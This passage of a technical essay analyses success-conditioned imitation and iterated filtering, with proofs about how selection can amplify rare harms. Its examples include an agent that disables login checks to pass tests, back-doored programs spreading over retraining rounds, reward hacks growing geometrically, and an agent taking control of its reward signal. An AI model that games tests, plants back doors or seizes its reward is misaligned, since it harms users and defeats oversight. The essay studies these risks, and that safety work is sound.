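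Chen and colleagues also compared their model with imitation of the best 10% of the data, ranked by return. On three sets of medium-quality data from simulated robots, the two methods scored within five points of each other, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Asking for a high return therefore works much like selecting a top fraction, as a quantilizer does, except that the model learns from all the data and the user chooses the target after training.

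With unlimited data, the model's behaviour has an exact formula, given by Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* For an action a in state s and a target return g, the model's probability of choosing a is

(base probability of a in s) × (chance of return g after a in s)/(chance of return g from s).

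Both chances assume that the base policy makes all the later decisions. Success conditioning follows the same formula, with success in place of g.

### Copying a lucky bet

The formula favours any action that often preceded the target return, whether the return came from the action or from luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with three actions. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. The recorded agent chose each a third of the time.

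Suppose the user asks for a return of 1. One of the gambles pays 1 half of the time and loses 2.5 on average. The safe action pays 1 every time, so among the episodes that paid 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble. A model that copies these episodes gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

Every episode the model copied had a return of 1. The gamble always won in those episodes, but when the model takes the gamble, it wins only half the time.

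Higher targets can make this worse. In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compare a sure payment of 10 with a 1% chance of 100. A model with a target of 100 always takes the 1% chance, which is worth 1 on average. In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) consider two even-odds bets, one that pays 10 or −10 and one that pays 6 or 4. A target of 10 always leads to the first bet, which averages 0, although the second averages 5. They worry most about self-driving cars. The same turn across an intersection can end safely or in a crash, depending on what other drivers do, and a car that copies only the driving that turned out best will act as if everyone else were going to cooperate.

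### When the model can deliver what the user asks for

Paster and colleagues prove that a model with unlimited data and memory of the whole episode always achieves the requested result if and only if knowing that result would not help predict the environment's chance events. A request to "take the safe action" meets this condition, but a request for a return of 1 does not, because knowing that the agent got 1 reveals that any gamble it took succeeded.

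Brandfonbrener and colleagues measure how much a little luck can matter. Suppose an episode has H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Let α be the probability that the base policy reaches the target return, and let ε be the largest chance that any step turns out differently from usual. If the target falls by each reward received, the model's average return is below the target by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

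For a ten-step task and a target that one episode in 100 reaches, the bound is 10,200 × ε. If ε is one in a million, the shortfall is at most about 0.01. If ε is one in 1,000, the bound is 10.2, which exceeds the highest possible return and so guarantees nothing. The factor 1/α corresponds to the 1/p in the earlier bounds. The rarer the target return, the more likely it is that episodes reached it by luck.

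When luck plays no part and the data contain the best possible return, asking for that return gives optimal behaviour. This explains the shortest paths, and also why the problem went unnoticed for a while, since most of the standard tests for these methods involve little or no chance. Even without luck, high returns may be too rare to learn from. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, a task of H steps, the model needs about 10^(H/2) episodes before it learns to prefer the better first move. For 20 steps, that is ten billion episodes.

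Paster and colleagues built tests that involve more chance. In a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, a decision transformer reached the goal in 57% of games. Training on all five million recorded steps instead of 5% of them made no difference, because more data only brings the model closer to the formula, and here the formula is wrong. Their method, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups that contain no information about luck, then labels each episode with its group's average return. It reached the goal in 81% of games. In Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes neglects one column, ESPER averaged 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for the decision transformer.

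Yang and colleagues similarly condition on a learned summary of the future and penalise any information in it about chance events. Villaflor and colleagues train separate models of the driver and the traffic, then choose the behaviour that does best under the worst traffic the traffic model predicts. A more recent robot model, *π*0.6* (2025), conditions on a yes-or-no label for whether an action was better than expected, which a second trained model estimates. All of these methods are meant to credit the action rather than the result, but they require learning something about how the environment behaves, which return-conditioning was supposed to avoid.

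### Russo's theorem

In these failures, a return-conditioned model falls short of the best policy or of the return it was asked for. Russo proves that success conditioning is still a cautious way of improving the base policy.

Let V(s) be the probability that the base policy eventually succeeds from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the same probability once it has taken action a there. V is the average of Q over the base policy's actions. Success conditioning multiplies the probability of each action by Q/V, so an action that doubles the chance of success becomes twice as common. Russo defines the action-influence of a state as

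(standard deviation of Q/average of Q)²,

taken over the base policy's actions. It is zero when the choice of action makes no difference to the chance of success.

The theorem concerns trust-region methods, which improve a policy in limited steps. They estimate a new policy's gain by looking at the states that the old policy visits, and they restrict how far the new policy can move because the estimate gets worse with distance. Russo shows that success conditioning is the exact solution to one such problem:

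maximise Σ d(s) × (average of Q(s, a) − V(s) under the new policy)

subject to Σ d⁺(s) × chi-squared(s) ≤ Σ d⁺(s) × influence(s).

Here d(s) is the average number of visits to state s per episode, d⁺(s) is the same average over successful episodes only, and chi-squared(s) is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's choices in s from the old policy's. TRPO, a widely used trust-region algorithm, limits a KL divergence instead, and the developer chooses the limit, whereas in success conditioning the data determine it.

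Apart from a constant factor, the estimated gain is an average of (density ratio − 1) × (Q/V − 1), weighted by visits in successful episodes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is largest for a given chi-squared divergence when the first factor is proportional to the second. Under success conditioning the two factors are equal, because the density ratio is Q/V.

Three quantities are also equal at every state: the relative gain in the chance of success from making one choice with the new policy, the chi-squared divergence, and the action-influence. The chi-squared divergence is the variance of Q/V, which equals the action-influence, the variance of Q divided by V². After one choice by the new policy, the chance of success is the average of Q × Q/V under the old policy. Dividing this by V and subtracting 1 gives the relative gain, which is also the variance of Q divided by V². If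 the new policy makes the later choices too, the gain is at least as large, so exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate.

It may hardly raise it either. Russo's example is a slot machine with two arms, which succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. The base policy pulls each arm half of the time and succeeds half of the time. Among the successes, 49.5% came from the first arm and 50.5% from the second, so these become the new probabilities. The new success rate is

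0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005.

The relative gain is 0.0001, which equals both the variance of the density ratios (0.99 and 1.01) and the action-influence, (0.005/0.5)². Always pulling the better arm would have raised the success rate a hundred times as much.

Conditioning on a success of probability p normally produces a chi-squared divergence of 1/p − 1, which would be 1 here. The policy's divergence is only a ten-thousandth of that because luck accounts for almost all the difference between success and failure. Asking for success therefore does little good or harm in this case.

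An example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues satisfies the same identity, though it looks very different. Suppose the base policy takes a good action 1% of the time and a bad action otherwise. The good action succeeds 99% of the time and the bad action 1%. Each action accounts for half of all successes, so the new policy takes each one half of the time. Brandfonbrener and colleagues count this as a failure, because the best policy would succeed 99% of the time and no other target return would help. But the success rate has risen from about 2% to 50%, a relative gain of 24, and the chi-squared divergence and the action-influence are also 24. Both descriptions are correct, because a policy can improve greatly on a poor base policy and still be far from the best one.

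### Thresholds that reward volatility

Many tasks give a varying reward rather than a success or failure. To apply the theorem to a reward between 0 and 1, a developer can label each episode a success with a probability equal to its reward, so an episode with a reward of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being labelled a success. The success rate then equals the average reward, and conditioning on success improves both.

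In practice developers usually set a threshold, and count an episode as a success if its reward exceeds it. Russo proves that, for a single choice, the gain in true reward from this rule, relative to the gain from the random labels, is

√(action-influence under the threshold/action-influence under the random labels) × correlation,

where the correlation is between how much each action helps under the threshold and how much it helps the true reward. A threshold can separate good actions from bad ones more sharply, which raises the first factor. If it is too high, it can also favour the wrong actions, which lowers the second factor and can make it negative.

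Russo illustrates this with 100 arms that the base policy pulls equally often. Ninety-nine of them are volatile, with an average reward of 0.5 but most rewards near 0 or 1. The last reliably gives a reward of about 0.9. Russo varies the shape of the volatile arms' reward distribution. The table uses the middle shape for all of them, a beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5. The reliable arm's rewards follow Russo's beta distribution with parameters 18 and 2. The base policy's average reward is 0.504.

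| What counts as success | Volatile arm succeeds | Reliable arm succeeds | New share of pulls for the reliable arm | New average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 50% | 90% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.85 | 25% | 80% | 3.1% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.95 | 14% | 25% | 1.7% | 0.507 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 6.4% | 1.5% | 0.24% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.85 gives 2.7 times the gain of the random labels. At 0.99, the reliable arm almost never meets the threshold, because it returns 0.9 rather than 1, and conditioning lowers the average reward. A company that asks its imitator for record-breaking results likewise risks getting erratic work instead of good work.

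### What luck does to the bound on harm

To see whether the harm bound of δ/p survives when luck is involved, we can follow the density ratio through an episode. The environment's chance events have the same probabilities whichever policy is acting, so only the agent's choices matter. For an episode with T choices, the ratio is

(Q₁/V₁) × (Q₂/V₂) × … × (Q_T/V_T),

where V₁ and Q₁ are the chances of success just before and just after the first choice, and so on.

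Without luck, nothing changes the chance of success between one choice and the next, so Q₁ equals V₂, Q₂ equals V₃, and so on, and the product of the ratios Q_t/V_t simplifies to Q_T/V₁. V₁ is p, and Q_T is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails, so successful episodes become exactly 1/p times as likely, as before. For example, if one good choice raises the chance of success from 1% to 10% and a second raises it to 100%, each choice becomes ten times as likely and the pair becomes 100 times as likely.

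When luck plays a part, the chance of success can change between choices. If it falls from Q₁ to a lower V₂, the terms no longer cancel, and the ratio gains a factor of Q₁/V₂. A setback that cuts the chance of success tenfold multiplies the ratio by ten, and ten setbacks that each halve it multiply the ratio by 1,024. Good luck lowers the ratio. The cap of 1/p still holds for an agent that makes a single choice before any luck comes in, as with the slot machines, because Q can't be more than 1. But the ratio can go far above the cap for an agent that has to respond to bad luck.

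### When only a harmful act can succeed

This example is derived from Russo's formula but does not appear in Russo's paper. Suppose the company's imitator now works as an agent that writes a program, runs the tests and reports back. In 90% of jobs, everything works and the tests pass. In the other 10%, a server that the tests depend on is down, and the only way to pass is to switch off the product's login checks, which would let anyone into customers' accounts. Programmers in this position switch off the checks one time in 10,000 and otherwise report that the tests failed.

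| | Server up (90% of jobs) | Server down (10%) | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, base policy | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 90.001% |
| Harm, base policy | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harm among successful episodes | 0 | 100% | 1 in 90,001 |
| Harm, success-conditioned policy | 0 | 100% | 10% |

The acceptance probability p is about 0.9, so the δ/p bound keeps the rate of harm among the successful episodes below about one in 90,000. The bound doesn't carry over to the success-conditioned policy, which does in each state what the base policy did there when it succeeded. When the server was down, the base policy succeeded only by switching off the login checks, so the new policy always switches them off in that state. Nearly all the successful episodes had a working server, but the new policy can't make the server work that often. The rate of harm therefore rises from one in 100,000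 to one in 10, a factor of 10,000, whereas the δ/p bound would have allowed a factor of only 1.11.

Russo's theorem holds throughout, and the success rate rises from 90.001% to 100%, as the identity predicts. The proof covers performance only as measured by the success criterion and does not limit any other harm, although Russo writes that exact success conditioning cannot "degrade performance or induce dangerous distribution shift".

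Tests of robots in simulation suggest that successful runs can be unsafe, though the conflict between success and safety is usually less drastic than in the server example. *SafeManip* (2026) found that in one set of tasks, 29% to 42% of each robot policy's runs broke at least one safety rule, and some of these runs succeeded. Each time a situation called for care, failed runs were about 1.7 to 7 times as likely as successful ones to break a rule, so selecting for success would probably make these robots safer on average. But in some cases described in *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which are closer to the server example, every policy tested reached the goal through the kind of contact that the benchmark penalises.

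The danger would be hard to see in the company's data, because only about 11 in every million successful episodes involve the login checks. Russo suggests monitoring how far the policy has moved by comparing the old and new models' choices in the states that successful episodes visit. Over all successful episodes, the difference comes to 0.11, which looks modest, but all of it comes from a state that appears in one of every 90,001 episodes. A sample of 10,000 successful episodes has about a 90% chance of missing that state. If the model trains on such a sample, its behaviour during an outage depends on how it generalises, as with the back doors earlier.

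Screening is also much less effective here than it was for finished programs. If a reviewer catches 99% of the episodes in which the agent switched off the login checks, the remaining 1% are still the only successes with the server down, so the ideal success-conditioned policy switches off the checks every time. Only a perfect screen removes the problem, and the formula is then undefined for that state because there are no successes left to imitate.

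Retrying whole jobs keeps the bound, as long as the luck in each attempt is independent. If the server may be back up by the next attempt, the company will nearly always succeed honestly within a few tries, and harm stays at one in 90,001 of the jobs it completes. If the outage lasts through every retry, p is effectively one in 10,000 for that job. Harm would then occur in about one in 2,000 of all jobs with a limit of 50 attempts, and in one in 10 with unlimited attempts.

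Russo treats text generation as free of chance, because each new word joins the text before it. This is right for a single prompt, and the δ/p bound holds. But a deployed model receives many different prompts, and a user's choice of prompt has the same effect as luck at the start of an episode. If 10% of coding tasks have faulty tests that only a cheat can pass, the table applies to them unchanged. The company therefore has to divide each task's δ by that task's p, because an average p of 0.9 offers no protection on the tasks where p is tiny.

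The problem arises in states where success is almost impossible, so the company can reduce it by counting honest behaviour as success there. If it accepted one in ten honest reports that the server was down, the chance of success in an outage would rise from one in 10,000 to about one in 10. The success-conditioned policy would then switch off the login checks in about one outage in 1,000, or one job in 10,000. If the company accepted every honest report, the policy would switch off the checks only as often as the programmers do.

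## Proofs: filtering and retraining in rounds

Developers rarely stop after one round of success conditioning. They fine-tune a model on its own successes, sample from the new model, filter its outputs and fine-tune again. Each round after the first filters outputs from the previous round's model instead of the original imitator of human behaviour. The bounds so far therefore limit how far each model moves from its predecessor, not how far it has moved from human behaviour.

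According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained several versions of its chat model only this way before adding reinforcement learning. The handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1's developers fine-tuned a model on curated reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on the resulting model's own best outputs, and applied reinforcement learning again. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical-world agents, filtering also comes between two stages of reinforcement learning. The developers drew four answers per query, kept about a million examples, and retrained from a clean pre-training checkpoint. Starting from a clean checkpoint doesn't undo the earlier selection, because the new training data came from the selected model. In *WHALE* (2026), the loop runs continuously, and each batch of accepted outputs is used to update the model that generates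 the next batch.

A single round of filtering often changes the probabilities of episodes only modestly. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), 221 of 1,320 episodes (17%) passed the first round, so conditioning exactly on passing would make any episode at most six times as likely. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains weather-reporting agents, 32% of the smaller model's attempts and 55% of the larger one's used the required tool and received full credit.

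### Repeating the same test

Suppose the company uses the same tests in every round, retraining is exact, and whether an output passes doesn't depend on luck. After the first round, the model follows P conditioned on passing, so everything it writes passes. Every later round therefore discards nothing and leaves the model unchanged. The KL divergence from the original imitator stays at ln(1/p), and the bound on harm stays at δ/p.

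Real retraining is inexact, and its errors can build up. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an ideal reinforcement learning update with pass-or-fail rewards keeps the outputs that pass in their original proportions. An actual update relies on a finite sample, and the next sample comes from the updated model, so nothing corrects a chance error. The paper also analyses a simpler loop in which a model trains on all its own outputs, good and bad. To a first approximation, each output's expected probability stays the same, but under a technical condition the model's diversity falls on average.

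Suppose a model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its latest training set, and one passing program in a million has a back door. Over many rounds, programs drop out by chance until only one is left. The probability that this program has a back door is one in a million, so the average rate of harm hasn't changed, but if it does have one, all the software the company ships will have it too.

### Raising the standard each round

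The effect of filtering accumulates over rounds when the standard rises as the model improves. Suppose the company keeps the fastest tenth of the model's programs in each round. After two rounds, the model follows the fastest hundredth of the original distribution, and after six, the fastest millionth. Each round adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, for a total of 13.8 nats.

The table shows how many samples the company needs to get 10,000 selected programs, if it also trains on 10,000 in each round.

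| Rounds | Share of the original distribution | KL divergence (nats) | Samples needed in rounds | Samples needed in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 13.8 | 600,000 | 10 billion |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 900,000 | 10 trillion |

Jermyn doubted that strong selection could be competitive, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the amount of selection. Filtering and retraining in rounds makes that growth linear. Reaching six standard deviations then takes about 90 samples per selected program instead of a billion, so limited computing power no longer keeps selection mild.

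The possible increase in harm is as large as in a single step, so if the base rate is one in a million, the bound is vacuous after six rounds. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor will measure 2.3 nats each time and miss the total.

How much computation this saves also depends on how the model generalises. The first 100,000 samples have only about a 10% chance of containing a program from the fastest millionth. To write such programs routinely by the sixth round, the model has to extrapolate from good programs to better ones, and it may not extrapolate to what an exceptional human would have written. Drawing billions of samples from the imitator takes a lot of computation, but it shows what the imitator's rarest programs look like.

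### Graded rewards

A company can also weight each program by its reward instead of discarding the worst. *SIFR* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training image generators, shows that, if retraining is exact, k rounds of this multiply the original probability of each output x by r(x)ᵏ, where r(x) is its reward, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. If one program has a reward of 0.9 and another has 0.6, the first becomes 1.5 times as likely relative to the second with each round, which compounds to a factor of about 58 after ten rounds and 3,300 after twenty.

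The same rule covers pass-or-fail tasks that involve luck, with the chance of success as the reward. In Russo's example of two slot machine arms that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round barely changes the policy, but after 230 rounds it pulls the better arm 99% of the time.

This kind of selection can happen without any developer planning it. Image services such as Midjourney offer several pictures per request, users pick a favourite, and the favourites end up in datasets that train later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models a user who sees K pictures and chooses each with a probability proportional to e raised to its reward. Each round of selection makes a picture at most K times as likely, so t rounds make it at most Kᵗ times as likely. With four pictures per request, ten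 rounds can make a picture up to about a million times as likely. If the highest-reward pictures start with positive probability, the model converges to the original distribution restricted to those pictures.

Ferbach and colleagues also retrained an image generator for ten rounds on a standard dataset with ten classes of object. When they rewarded pictures that a classifier labelled as aeroplanes, the generator ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. When they rewarded the classifier's confidence, whatever the class, the proportions of the classes still became steadily more unequal. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and repeated selection and retraining amplified the difference.

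### Refreshing the data after every step

The calculations so far assume that each round trains the model fully before sampling again. Russo also considers what happens when the developer takes only N small training steps per round. With a large N, the model approaches the old model conditioned on success. With N = 1, it never settles on any such target, because the data change after every step. Russo proves that the direction of the step is then

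−(gradient of the imitation loss) = (1/ρ) × (gradient of ρ),

where ρ is the model's current success rate. To see why, note that averaging over successful episodes is the same as averaging over all episodes with a weight of 1/ρ on successes and 0 on failures. The weighted average of the gradient of the log-probability is the gradient of ρ divided by ρ.

The right-hand side is the update of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, apart from the factor 1/ρ, which only changes the step size. Training a model to imitate its own successes, with fresh data at every step, is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning. The human distribution is only the starting point, and no fixed density ratio limits how far the final model can move from it.

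An example with three programs shows how the old cap fails. Two pass the tests, with starting probabilities of 2% and 1%, and the third fails. Conditioning on passing would keep the ratio between the first two at two to one and make each 33 times as likely. Suppose instead that the model has one adjustable number per program, the program's log-probability before rescaling, and follows the gradient of ρ in tiny steps. Each step raises the numbers of the passing programs in proportion to their current probabilities, so the more common program gains more. The ratio between them is six to one when half of the model's output passes, and 26 to one when 96% passes. The leading program is then 46 times as likely as at the start, which exceeds the cap of 33 even with no sampling noise and perfect tests. If that program is a cheat, training favours it over honest but rarer solutions.

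### A penalty instead of a cap

Developers often counter this drift with a KL penalty, which leads towards conditioning on success when rewards are pass-or-fail. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the penalty in a way that also covers graded rewards.

Let Q* be the distribution that multiplies each output's base probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and divides by a constant Z, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The training objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, then equals

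β × ln Z − β × (KL divergence of the policy from Q*).

The first term is fixed, so the best policy is Q*. In Bayesian terms, the base model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and Q* is the posterior. The conditioning is soft, so low-reward outputs become rarer but don't disappear. Filtering and penalised training are two ways to approximate a posterior. Korbak and colleagues point out that this Bayesian view separates two possible failures, choosing a bad target and approximating a good one badly.

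The penalty discourages divergence but sets no firm limit on it. Suppose ordinary programs get a reward of 0.5, and the one program in a million with a back door gets 1. With β = 0.05, Q* makes back doors about 22,000 times as common relative to other programs, so they appear in 2% of the output. The KL divergence is only 0.19 nats. Conditioning on a coin flip produces a larger divergence, yet could at most double the rate of harm. With β = 0.025, back doors appear in 99.8% of the output. Rewards between 0 and 1 do cap the density ratio at e^(1/β), but for β = 0.05 that cap is about 485 million.

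Rounds of selection have the same effect as a weaker penalty. Ferbach and colleagues show that as the number of pictures per choice grows, the result of t rounds approaches the optimal policy for β = 1/t. Going from twenty rounds to forty therefore lowers β from 0.05 to 0.025, which would raise back doors from 2% of the output to nearly all of it.

The penalty may also matter less in practice than in theory. Hubinger and colleagues cite evidence that an explicit penalty yields more proxy reward than stopping training at the same KL divergence, but no more true reward.

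### Would a reward hack spread slowly?

In *safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks (2022) proposed the loop as a safer alternative to standard reinforcement learning. A decision transformer first learns from human episodes, then acts on its own and adds the resulting episodes to the training data. Marks argued that such an agent would start with human habits, such as not knocking over vases, and would take up new behaviour gradually. If it happened to find a deceptive strategy, the model would still assign that strategy a low probability for many rounds, which would give people time to intervene. Marks preferred to condition on a high percentile of past rewards, as a quantilizer does, and was more nervous about weighting episodes by e raised to the reward.

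The writer Gwern Branwen disagreed, arguing that a model that has learned how its environment works may need to see a reward hack only once before it can plan to use it. If rewards have clustered around 100 and one episode earns 10,000, a sensible learner would conclude that it had misjudged the range of possible rewards, and its estimate of the 95th-percentile reward might jump at once.

Marks replied with an example of an agent that remembers 10,000 episodes, including one hack, and aims for the top 5%, or 500 episodes. A model that always hacked would predict the other 499 badly, so training shouldn't produce such a model. Marks added that the software computes the target from the stored episodes, so the model's beliefs about the range of rewards don't affect the target. Branwen answered that "probably" is a weak safety property, and that an agent with enough control over its reward could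 use the hack to hit a moderate target exactly.

If the model fits its data well, Marks is right about the first update, after which the agent hacks in one episode in 500. But the number of hacks then grows geometrically. If each round replaces all 10,000 episodes, the expected number of hacks goes from 1 to 20, 400 and 8,000, and in the fourth round every episode is a hack. Growth is slower if each round keeps the old episodes and adds only 1,000 new ones. Hacks then roughly triple per round and fill the top 5% after about six rounds. People would have a few rounds to notice, provided they can recognise a hack. The arithmetic can't exclude Branwen's sudden switch, which could still happen if the network generalises beyond the frequencies in its data. Exponential weighting would also produce a sudden switch, since a reward of 10,000 would immediately outweigh everything else.

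### Keeping human data in the mix

Marks also suggested drawing a fixed share of the training data, such as 50%, from the original human episodes in every round. Whether this restores a cap depends on how strong the selection is. Let h be the human share, let K be the most that one round of selection can multiply any output's probability, and let M be the largest density ratio relative to people so far. After the next round, the largest ratio is at most

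h + (1 − h) × K × M.

If (1 − h) × K is less than 1, this never exceeds h/(1 − (1 − h)K), however many rounds follow. The condition requires the human share h to be above 1 − 1/K. Keeping the top tenth means K = 10, so more than 90% of the data must be human. Under the same condition, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the KL divergence never exceeds the logarithm of h/(1 − (1 − h)K).

The next table follows a cheat that starts at one program in a million and always ranks in the top tenth.

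| Human share of the data | Cheats after 3 rounds | After 6 rounds | After 9 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.014% | 1.8% | 50% |
| 95% | 0.00018% | 0.00019% | 0.00019% |

When half the data is human, the cheat takes about three more rounds to make up all the selected data. Marks's agent would cheat more than the table shows, because it conditions on high reward again when it acts. It can therefore cheat every time once cheats make up half of what the model has learned.

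A human share of 95% limits the cheat to at most 1.9 times its original rate, but it puts the same limit on every other output, including the excellent ones. However many rounds the company runs, its programs therefore can't improve more than they would from a single selection of the top 53%. The company keeps its safety guarantee by giving up nearly all the benefit of the loop.

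## Proofs: how selection magnifies the imitator's own errors

The bounds so far start from the imitator's own harm rate, which equals the programmer's only if the imitation is exact. A trained imitator always differs somewhat from the people it copies. If its errors include back doors that pass the tests, selection multiplies these just as it multiplies the programmer's back doors, and the imitator may produce far more of them than the programmer does.

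### The harm bound for an imperfect imitator

Let δ and p now be the programmer's own probabilities of planting a back door and of passing the tests. Suppose the imitator differs from the programmer by at most ε in total variation, so that no event's probability differs by more than ε. The imitator then plants back doors with probability at most δ + ε, and it passes with probability at least p − ε. After conditioning on a pass, the harm rate is therefore at most

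(δ + ε)/(p − ε).

Suppose δ is one in a million and ε is 0.01. If half of the programmer's programs pass, the bound is 0.010001/0.49, or about 2%, compared with two in a million for an exact imitator. If only 2% pass, the bound is 0.010001/0.01, which is just above 1 and so guarantees nothing. Both bounds would be almost the same if the programmer never planted a back door, because nearly all of the numerator is ε.

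This bound is slightly too pessimistic because it assumes that the imitator's errors both add back doors that pass and lower the pass rate by the full ε. But back-doored programs that pass also count toward the pass rate. At most δ + ε of the imitator's output is harmful and passes, and at least p − δ − ε is harmless and passes, so the harmful share of the passing programs is at most (δ + ε)/p. An imitator can reach this limit, which for p = 0.02 only requires replacing half of the harmless passing programs with back-doored ones.

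| Programmer's pass rate p | Exact imitator, δ/p | ε = 0.01, simple bound | ε = 0.01, sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0002% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 0.005% | vacuous | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | vacuous | vacuous |

Either way, the guarantee becomes useless once p is close to ε. *Independent Process Approximations for Random Combinatorial Structures* (2013), a mathematics paper on objects such as random permutations, warns that for approximations in general, the event to condition on must have a probability that is "large relative to the original approximation error". It proves that conditioning raises the total variation to at most 1.5 × ε/p.

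Whether the worst case occurs depends on the kind of errors the imitator makes. The tests remove garbled programs that hardly ever run, but errors that pass the tests behave like the rare source that always passes. To keep the sharper bound within twice its value for an exact imitator, ε must be no larger than δ, which is one in a million here.

### Training controls KL in the other direction

Training limits ε, but only loosely. *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) expresses the average log-loss as the demonstrator's entropy (how unpredictable the demonstrator is) plus the forward KL divergence between demonstrator and imitator, which is averaged over what the demonstrator does. A developer can use the loss to tell which of two imitators is closer to people, but not how close either one is, because nobody knows the entropy of human programming.

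Pinsker's inequality bounds ε by √(KL/2). Guaranteeing an ε of at most 0.01 this way requires a forward KL of at most 0.0002 nats over the whole program. An imitator with a forward KL of 0.001 nats per token reaches a total of 1 nat on a 1,000-token program, where the bound on ε is about 0.71.

The forward KL also gives little weight to the errors that matter most for safety. Suppose the programmer never writes back doors, while the imitator writes them in 1% of programs and otherwise matches the programmer exactly. Every program the programmer might write is 0.99 times as likely under the imitator, so the forward KL is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. The reverse KL, which averages over the imitator's programs, is infinite because the imitator writes some programs the programmer never would.

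The table shows the highest back-door rate the imitator can have when one of the two divergences is at most 0.01 nats.

| Programmer's back-door rate | Forward KL at most 0.01 | Reverse KL at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.0% | 0.16% |
| 1 in a billion | 1.0% | 0.08% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0 |

A reverse KL limit is still weak for rare harms, as earlier calculations showed, but it tightens as the programmer becomes safer, whereas a forward KL limit does not. Forward KL penalizes the opposite mistake most heavily, becoming infinite if the imitator gives zero probability to anything the programmer does. An imitator that is unsure what a person would do therefore scores better by spreading its probability widely than by ruling actions out.

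Training on the reverse KL would fix the direction, but it requires the demonstrator's probability for each of the imitator's outputs. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) studies this training for a student model that learns from a teacher model, whose probabilities can be computed. But a human programmer can't say how likely they were to write a given program. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) makes the same point about expert demonstrations, which can be used to estimate the forward KL but not the reverse.

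The KL penalty in reinforcement learning averages over the new policy's outputs, as safety requires, but it compares the new policy with the imitator rather than with the programmer. A policy close to the imitator can be far from the programmer, even when the imitator is close to the programmer. In their work on KL-penalised reinforcement learners, Cohen and colleagues prove that, however small a limit one sets, the new policy's KL from the imitator and the forward KL between programmer and imitator can both be below it while the new policy's KL from the programmer is infinite.

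Suppose the programmer never plants a back door, while the imitator and the new policy both plant one with the same small probability, either half the limit on the forward KL or one half, whichever is less. Then the new policy's KL from the imitator is zero and the forward KL is below the limit, but the new policy can do something the programmer never does.

Before any selection in this example, the small limit keeps back doors rare. Selection can then make them common, because raising their rate from 1% to 50% takes only 1.6 nats, the same as for passing programs.

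### What a Bayesian imitator can't rule out

The main theorem in the same paper shows that errors of this kind are unavoidable for an idealised imitator, however much human behaviour it has observed. The imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that starts with every model of behaviour a computer program can express. Each model gets an initial weight of 2^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs get more weight. The imitator updates these weights by Bayes' rule after each observed human action and predicts the next action with the weighted average of all the models.

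Suppose that an unprecedented event E happens, and that a short program can recognise it. Cohen and colleagues ask how much an agent would have to differ from the imitator to start pursuing reward almost optimally.

For each model in the imitator's collection, the proof builds a twin that behaves exactly like the original until E happens. From then on, the twin searches for a policy whose expected reward exceeds a target just below the maximum, and follows that policy.

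The twin's program is at most Δ bits longer than the original's. The extra code describes the reward function, the event E and a number that fixes the target, and contains standard instructions for the search. The twin's initial weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.

Before E, the two models make identical predictions. Evidence can't favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays the same however long training lasts. All the original models' weights add up to 1, so the twins' weights add up to at least 2^(−Δ). After E, the imitator must therefore give every course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The log of the density ratio never exceeds Δ × ln 2, and neither does its average, so

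KL divergence of the reward-seeking policy from the imitator ≤ Δ × ln 2.

The humans may never have behaved anything like this. An agent that gets the most reward it can within this KL budget must do at least as well as the policy in the proof. If the only way to get near-maximal reward is to take control of the reward signal, the penalty won't stop a sufficiently clever agent from doing so.

A cap on the density ratio doesn't solve this problem, although it protected much better than a KL limit in the earlier proofs, because the reward-seeking policy satisfies a cap of 2^Δ relative to the imitator. The earlier guarantees still hold relative to the imitator, but they no longer imply much about the programmer.

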